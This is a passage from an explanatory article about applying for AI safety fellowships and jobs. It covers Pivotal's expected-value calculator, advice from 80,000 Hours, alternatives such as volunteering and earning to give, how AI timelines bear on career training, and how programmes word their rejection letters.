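Later applications take less work because applicants can reuse material. Yeedrag reused polished answers from the MATS form, and Astra accepted the same references and coding score. Yeedrag spent about 60 hours on seven applications and received three offers, a much better result than most people can expect.

### Pivotal's calculator

Pivotal, the London fellowship, has published a formula for deciding whether an application is worth the time. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* treats it as a bet:

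expected value = chance of acceptance × (stipend and expenses + intangible value − income forgone) + value of information − hours spent × value of an hour

Intangible value covers contacts, mentoring and the good the applicant expects to do. The value of information is the worth of what the applicant learns by applying, even if they fail, and Pivotal sets it at £10.

One of its fictional examples is an undergraduate with a 2% chance of acceptance. The fellowship is worth £7,500 in money (a £6,000 stipend plus about £1,500 in travel, housing and meals) and £8,000 in intangible value. They would give up £3,000 from part-time work, and they spend four hours applying, valued at £20 an hour. The result is 0.02 × (7,500 + 8,000 − 3,000) + 10 − 80, or £180, so they should apply. The result can be lower for a professional with a 10% chance. If they value the intangible benefits at £10,000, would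 give up £16,000 in salary and spend three hours applying at £60 an hour, the result is −£20. If they finish in two hours, it is £40.

By this formula, even a long run of rejections needn't be a reason to stop. The undergraduate breaks even at a chance of success of just under 0.6%. At the 1.3% left after ten rejections in the invented example, an application is still worth about £94. Without the £8,000 of intangible value, the same application would lose about £11. The result therefore depends heavily on the intangible value, which applicants have to guess, and people who believe that AI threatens everyone will tend to guess high.

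A discouraged applicant replied to Pivotal's post with several objections, including that chances are probably skewed, with a few exceptional people likely to get in and most applicants having almost no chance. MATS's figures support this. Pivotal does warn in the post that nobody is a random draw from the pool, but mainly to reassure readers that their chances may be above average. Someone with ten rejections should usually assume that their chances are below average.

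The applicant also pointed out that people looking for work often give up another application, not free time, when they apply. An opening with better odds is more likely to lead to an interview, which teaches more than a rejection without feedback, and to leave the applicant with several offers at once to compare. Pivotal answered that the value placed on an hour of an applicant's time already covers most of this, and that what someone would do during the fellowship itself matters far more because it lasts over a hundred times longer than applying. It thought other applications usually taught too little to matter. It agreed that the intangible value of the alternative, such as contacts made in a current job, should count against the fellowship.

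The last objection was that sending out many unlikely applications is demoralising. Pivotal agreed and suggested including this in the hourly cost of applying: £5 for someone who enjoys applying at the weekend, perhaps £200 for someone who finds it extremely unpleasant. At £200 an hour, the undergraduate's result falls from £180 to −£540, and it is negative at any rate above £65. So for someone worn down by rejection, how much they dread applying may matter more than their chance of success.

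Pivotal was recruiting when it published the calculator, and its closing advice leans towards applying. It tells readers who feel that a negative result is wrong to trust their gut and apply, and those unsure about a positive result to trust the numbers and apply. It does give an example of someone who shouldn't apply, a well-paid person with a 1% chance who isn't sure about working in AI safety. Pivotal also admits that the formula values every pound equally, although losing some savings is very different from being unable to pay rent.

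### What should have changed

Reapplying makes the most sense when the application has improved. Some improvements take months, like the research projects of the 2024 MATS applicant, but others are quick. Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals, received over 700 applications for its first cohort. In *Lateral Workshop applications*, Jacob writes that the largest group of unsuccessful applicants hadn't absorbed the field's priorities, which he thinks wouldn't take very long to learn. The organisers interviewed nearly everyone who explained those priorities clearly. They also marked down vague language and found that text written by language models consistently did worse, because it made good applicants sound like everyone else. Jacob admits that the reviewers surely misread a handful of people, and some strong candidates were rejected only because there wasn't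 enough room.

An applicant who has done none of this and sends the same application to the same programme has less reason for hope. A MATS staff member reports in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that measures of fellows' technical ability have risen consistently, so last year's application may face stronger competition this year. The applicant might then do more good by using the time elsewhere. *Stop applying and get to work* is by someone who gave up after about seven months of prioritising applications and began offering specific help to existing projects. One commenter preferred to put roughly 80% of the time into projects and 20% into applying for roles that seemed a good fit.

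## What do 80,000 Hours and community organisers advise, and does it help?

80,000 Hours has encouraged many people to try for AI safety jobs, and its staff and writers have been replying to disappointed applicants since at least 2019. That April, two months after the pseudonymous account of 20 failed applications, Koehler (2019) published *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations*. Koehler, who was about to join 80,000 Hours, acknowledged how hard EA jobs were to get and noted a feeling that the community undervalued other ways of doing good.

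### What 80,000 Hours has told applicants

In a 2023 online question session, someone who had applied to more than five fellowships asked what 80,000 Hours would say to people disenchanted by the lack of places in AI safety. The advisers agreed that the shortage of mentors was frustrating. One conceded that some people who tried technical safety work would never get a job in it, but was comfortable recommending it because machine learning skills are also useful for advising policymakers, working in information security or earning to give as an engineer. The advisers mainly recommended entering through academia or software engineering, where they thought the bottleneck was much smaller than in EA fellowships.

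This defence works best for people who learned to program or train models. It applies less to someone who spent a year on unpaid fieldbuilding or learning the vocabulary of alignment, which few other employers value. It may also have weakened for beginners since 2023, because the employers MATS interviewed expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work.

In June 2023 the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez described her own rejections in 80,000 Hours' *How to cope with rejection in your career*. Nine of the ten PhD programmes she applied to had turned her down, as had several research organisations and, in 2018, 80,000 Hours. She advises telling friends about an application beforehand, so that there is nothing to hide afterwards, and looking for lessons only once the first sadness has passed. Her rejection email from 80,000 Hours gave specific feedback and encouraged her to stay in the same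 kind of research. She did, and a year and a half later 80,000 Hours invited her to apply again. Most rejected applicants don't get such an email, so her story is evidence for the value of detailed feedback at least as much as for the value of persistence.

In a later workshop, *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating*, an 80,000 Hours adviser writes that many callers already want an impactful career but need help finding a job. The adviser says that such a job need not be at an EA organisation or on the 80,000 Hours job board. Callers could look at neglected areas, such as policy in US states or smaller countries, or spend six to twelve months building a skill that employers lack. Because organisations sometimes find no good candidate, the adviser also thinks that most people apply for too few jobs.

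80,000 Hours' 2025 survey of 38 leaders was more encouraging. Several leaders said that, outside technical research, talented people or those with one to three years of relevant experience might need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to get hired. Barnes, who manages the job board, concluded that readers "don't need 10+ years or a niche skill set", and often just need initiative and a willingness to learn. But some of the people the leaders found hardest to recruit had quite niche profiles, such as Mandarin speakers and European citizens with AI context. The leaders were also describing what can be enough to get hired, and Barnes gives no figure for how many applicants with that background get a job.

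In May 2026 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said on its podcast that people could get into operations, communications or policy roles "in just a couple of months", even without a background in AI. He recommended a guide to entering AI safety in three months, written by a colleague who works as an adviser. The adviser reports that almost everyone they had advised who found work in the field had followed the guide's steps, but doesn't say how many others followed them without finding work. The guide warns that some readers will first need a year or so in a job outside the field.

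### Do these messages mislead people?

Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked how pressing problems could be short of people when every vacancy seemed to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. The question was about EA jobs in general. Barnes replied that many of these applicants lack context or the particular skills for the job, and that organisations often can't manage more staff. Nick was not convinced, because technology companies that urgently needed people during the pandemic had hired imperfect candidates and trained them. Nick also asked why funders weren't paying to develop more managers if managers were the real shortage.

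Another commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to keep advertising but also tell people how many jobs there were. They compared the situation to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over a city and runs out after 50 customers. Even if the tacos are as good as promised, people who drove across town for nothing will conclude that the restaurant is badly run, and may not come back. A parent with small children and a demanding job asked for the same information. The parent said it was fine if recent graduates of elite colleges could fill all the vacancies, but added, "I'd like to know that".

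The best argument for 80,000 Hours' approach is that frank warnings may put off the wrong people. One commenter doubted that anyone could explain how few applicants fit these jobs without putting off some of the great candidates charities need. *Recovering from Rejection*, also about EA jobs in general, gives an example. Its writer reached the last stage at two of the most selective EA organisations, took both rejections as proof of being unqualified, and nearly gave up on a career they later succeeded in. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* is by someone who in 2023 expected to need several years of preparation but found a job three months after leaving software. Low published acceptance rates might have deterred either of them.

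But these two people needed better information about their own chances, and keeping quiet about the general odds doesn't provide it. Someone who reaches a final round should hear that this is unusual, and so should someone who has failed 20 first screens. An adviser can tell them so in a private call, but not in a newsletter. Barnes's summary of the survey went out in a newsletter that now has over 500,000 subscribers, and it pointed readers to about 300 AI safety roles.

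80,000 Hours has generally been franker with people who are already struggling, as in the question session and the workshop, than in material that reaches newcomers. Its claims about what employers need are mostly accurate, but when those claims leave out the odds of being hired, they probably keep the applicant pool growing and leave many people expecting too much.

It is also doubtful that a bigger pool helps employers much. A commenter on Nick's post argued that if only a tenth as many people applied, the best of them would not be noticeably worse and the community would waste far less time. That would be wrong if a few applicants were far better than the rest and employers could recognise them. But MATS had difficulty ranking its top fifth, which suggests that employers often can't recognise them.

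### Alternatives to another application

guneyulasturker (2025), in *Rejected from all the “EA” Jobs you applied for?*, suggests spending five years, or about 10,000 of the 80,000 hours in a career, in an ordinary job and then coming back. The post describes two people for whom something like this worked. One couldn't find a communications job in EA, worked elsewhere for three or four years while volunteering and blogging, and now leads communications at the School of Moral Ambition, a nonprofit that encourages people into high-impact careers. The other retrained in data science, spent three years as an AI consultant and became research director at a think tank that serves animal advocates. Neither ended up in AI safety, and the post doesn't describe anyone who tried this and failed.

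An ordinary job pays a salary and suits people who were rejected for lack of professional experience. The main drawback is that AI safety employers value knowledge of the field, which people working elsewhere have to acquire and keep up in their spare time. Ordinary jobs are less useful to people who already have 15 years of experience and lack only that knowledge.

Earning to give suits people who can earn a high salary, and the workshop adviser thought it could be the best option for some, especially where a cause is short of money. In AI safety, its value depends on what the money can buy. Todd gives METR as an example of an opportunity for donors. METR evaluates AI models and has about 30 promising projects, but enough staff for only one or two per quarter. A donation will help only if METR can find and manage more people. Donors may achieve more by supporting work that Coefficient Giving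 doesn't fund. Rejected applicants can also find the advice galling. One complained that the movement had presented these careers as realistic, urged people to commit, and was now telling them to get a job elsewhere and donate. Another commenter thought donors needed local groups where they would feel needed.

Part-time projects let people keep their income. A commenter on *Stop applying and get to work* thought most people could find four to eight hours a week for them. Another, who couldn't afford to give up a salary, had organised mentoring programmes and led a project at AI Safety Camp. Part-time projects suit people with dependants or debts, but progress is slow and the hours can grow, as they did for Marais.

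Pauliina, who wrote *Stop applying and get to work* in November 2025, recommends a more complete break from applications for people who have short AI timelines, keep getting rejected, can motivate themselves and have a financial safety net. She suggests they choose the risk they most want to reduce, pick up to three promising ways to reduce it, and offer specific help to people already working on them. An organiser who encouraged her to write the post once handed over an organisation to a volunteer who had been helping competently for a while. But most cold approaches also fail, and a mentor found this way usually can't provide a stipend or a group of peers.

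Volunteers still need money. One commenter recommended having enough savings to last at least six months longer than planned, and preferably a year. The commenter advised anyone with less than about three years of savings to keep their job and start in the evenings, allowing two years for the work and one to find another source of income. Pauliina replied that people who spend months on applications are already working unpaid, so they might as well do something useful. She also thought that organisations would rather hire a volunteer whose work they had seen than run a recruitment round. Her reply is a good answer for people who would volunteer in the time they now spend on applications, but it doesn't resolve the problem for those who quit a job to volunteer.

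Readers also worried about exploitation. When one suggested that rejection emails should link to the post, another felt uneasy about a funder refusing to pay people and then encouraging them to do the work for free. Pauliina believed that most AI safety organisations act in good faith and pay valuable contributors when they can. But a volunteer may spend months finding out whether an organisation can pay, and only people with savings can wait that long. One participant had worked full time for five years without a salary and spent most of their savings. This seemed acceptable because they didn't expect to need money after superintelligent AI arrives, but they could be left short of money if they are wrong.

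Amateur work can also harm the cause. A commenter warned that this can happen when people attempt lobbying without the right skills, contacts and credentials. Pauliina said she had low-risk help in mind, such as correcting mistakes on an organisation's website. But she had herself advocated for an international treaty on AI, relying on frequent feedback and on better-informed people to tell her if she was doing harm. This approach should work fairly well for someone helping an established team, but it is less reliable for someone campaigning alone, whom nobody has a duty to supervise.

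### Is there time to train?

Spending five years building skills is useful only if there is time afterwards to use them. In 2025, guneyulasturker recommended five years of skill-building, partly because even leading believers in short timelines put their probability at about 50% or less. That is no longer true of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*. It sharply shortened its forecasts in its November 2026 timelines update, and everyone who wrote the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

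Career advisers usually recommend planning for a range of dates when human-level AI might arrive. In 2023, Alex Lawsen, who then managed the advisers at 80,000 Hours, explained that people with "ten-year timelines" tend to mean they see a 50% chance of human-level AI within ten years. That is perhaps 15% in the first three years and 35% in the next seven, with the other 50% spread over many decades. The year in which someone can help most may not be the year AI is most likely to arrive. A person who needs five years to become useful could not help much if it arrived in three, so they lose little by planning for later dates.

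Suppose that human work matters only until AI overtakes human researchers, and that *p* is the chance of this happening before someone finishes training. Training is then the better choice if it would make them more than 1/(1 − *p*) times as useful as they would be starting now. That threshold is twice as useful if *p* is 50%, five times if it is 80%, and ten times if it is 90%. A beginner who can contribute almost nothing today might manage even a tenfold increase, but an experienced manager who could help an organisation next month probably couldn't.

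The calculation leaves out what people learn by doing the work. Lawsen thought anyone offered a good job in the field should usually take it, because it is also the best training. He was more worried about recent graduates who turn down a strong internship or PhD place to do independent research because they think time is short. They often work alone with little feedback and have little to show a later employer.

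Todd's more recent advice is similar. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, he suggests that people ask when their own impact will peak, and argues that all but the most extreme views leave time to prepare. On his own organisation's podcast, he described three scenarios, from human-level AI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest. A new graduate and a senior official have very different opportunities to help now. When 80,000 Hours announced its shift towards AI, it instead asked readers to consider whether their actions fitted their "best-guess timelines". Someone who follows that literally could put too much weight on a single date.

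The AI Futures Project's forecast is close to the extreme that Todd set aside. For anyone who accepts it, a five-year plan depends on the forecast being wrong or on governments and companies slowing AI down. Most rejected applicants would be safer taking shorter steps, such as a job that builds savings and a useful skill within a year, combined with a small project in the field. That would leave them better off whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

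### Better rejection letters

Organisers have focused on how they reject people. This can't create more jobs, and *Thank You For Your Time*, the 2023 survey of EA job seekers, says the same about its own recommendations. But organisers can tell people where they stand and what to try next. In 2026 an organiser at the Lisbon AI Safety Hub, who had received many rejections, collected rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all of them encouraged people to reapply. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, which can frustrate people who have already taken all its courses.

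The organiser separates near misses from three other groups of rejected applicants. One group needs more skills or context and should try an easier programme first. Another applied to the wrong stream, such as a technical fellowship when governance would suit them better. The third group are long shots who might not be a good fit even with more training.

ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter. It invites overqualified applicants to teach, puts near misses on a waiting list and directs people who applied to the wrong stream to a better one. Constellation tells rejected applicants what made past applicants stand out. MATS sends different letters at different stages, and one person who reached the third stage received long comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model. Horizon, which places people in policy jobs in Washington,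 offers the most help. It invites its best rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop there, gives them $400 in credit for application reviews and adds them to lists of promising candidates.

Sending a set of letters takes little work once someone has written it, but reviewers have to sort the applicants first. Individual feedback takes more time and can create legal risk if it suggests the employer discriminated. A commenter with experience of large recruitment rounds suggested general feedback for people rejected at the first screen and personal feedback for finalists. Programmes can also publish common mistakes, as Jacob did for Lateral Workshop.

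Kindness can make rejection letters less informative. The Lisbon organiser's template for long shots tells them that there were many more strong applicants than places and that they shouldn't read too much into the decision. Another programme could send the same message to someone who narrowly missed a place. If long shots believe it, they may keep applying when they would be better off doing something else.

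Some proposals would have programmes share information about applicants. A former MATS fellow wants programmes to write references for promising applicants they reject, giving their strengths, main weakness and the reason for the decision, so that other programmes can assess these applicants faster. Writing a reference takes much longer than sending a standard rejection email, and the system works only if programmes trust each other's judgement. A shared database like the one Kairos is planning would need less writing, but it raises questions about data protection. 80,000 Hours (2026) is also expanding its headhunting, and advertised a role that includes building partnerships with fellowships and improving the information it collects on candidates.

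Sharing verdicts could hurt some applicants. Programmes often disagree about the same person, as they did about yeedrag. If all the other programmes could see the first one's verdict, a mistaken "long shot" label could lead several of them to reject someone they would otherwise have accepted. Sharing only positive recommendations would avoid most of this problem.

No published evidence shows that any of these reforms reduces distress or keeps people in the field. The Lisbon organiser compared letters but did not track the people who received them. In the 2026 interviews with 18 experienced career changers, seven said they had reached a point where carrying on felt unsustainable, but nobody tested whether better feedback would have helped.

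The case for referrals rests on stories like the one in *Recovering from Rejection*. After a second final-round rejection, its writer happened to fill in an 80,000 Hours survey for people interested in operations, which led to an invitation to apply to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy hired someone else but referred the writer to a workshop for people seeking similar jobs, where the writer met employers and heard about many vacancies for the first time. The writer sent seven or eight applications over the next six months, and one led to a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had run the workshop. The writer attributes this mostly to luck, having often ignored such emails and surveys.
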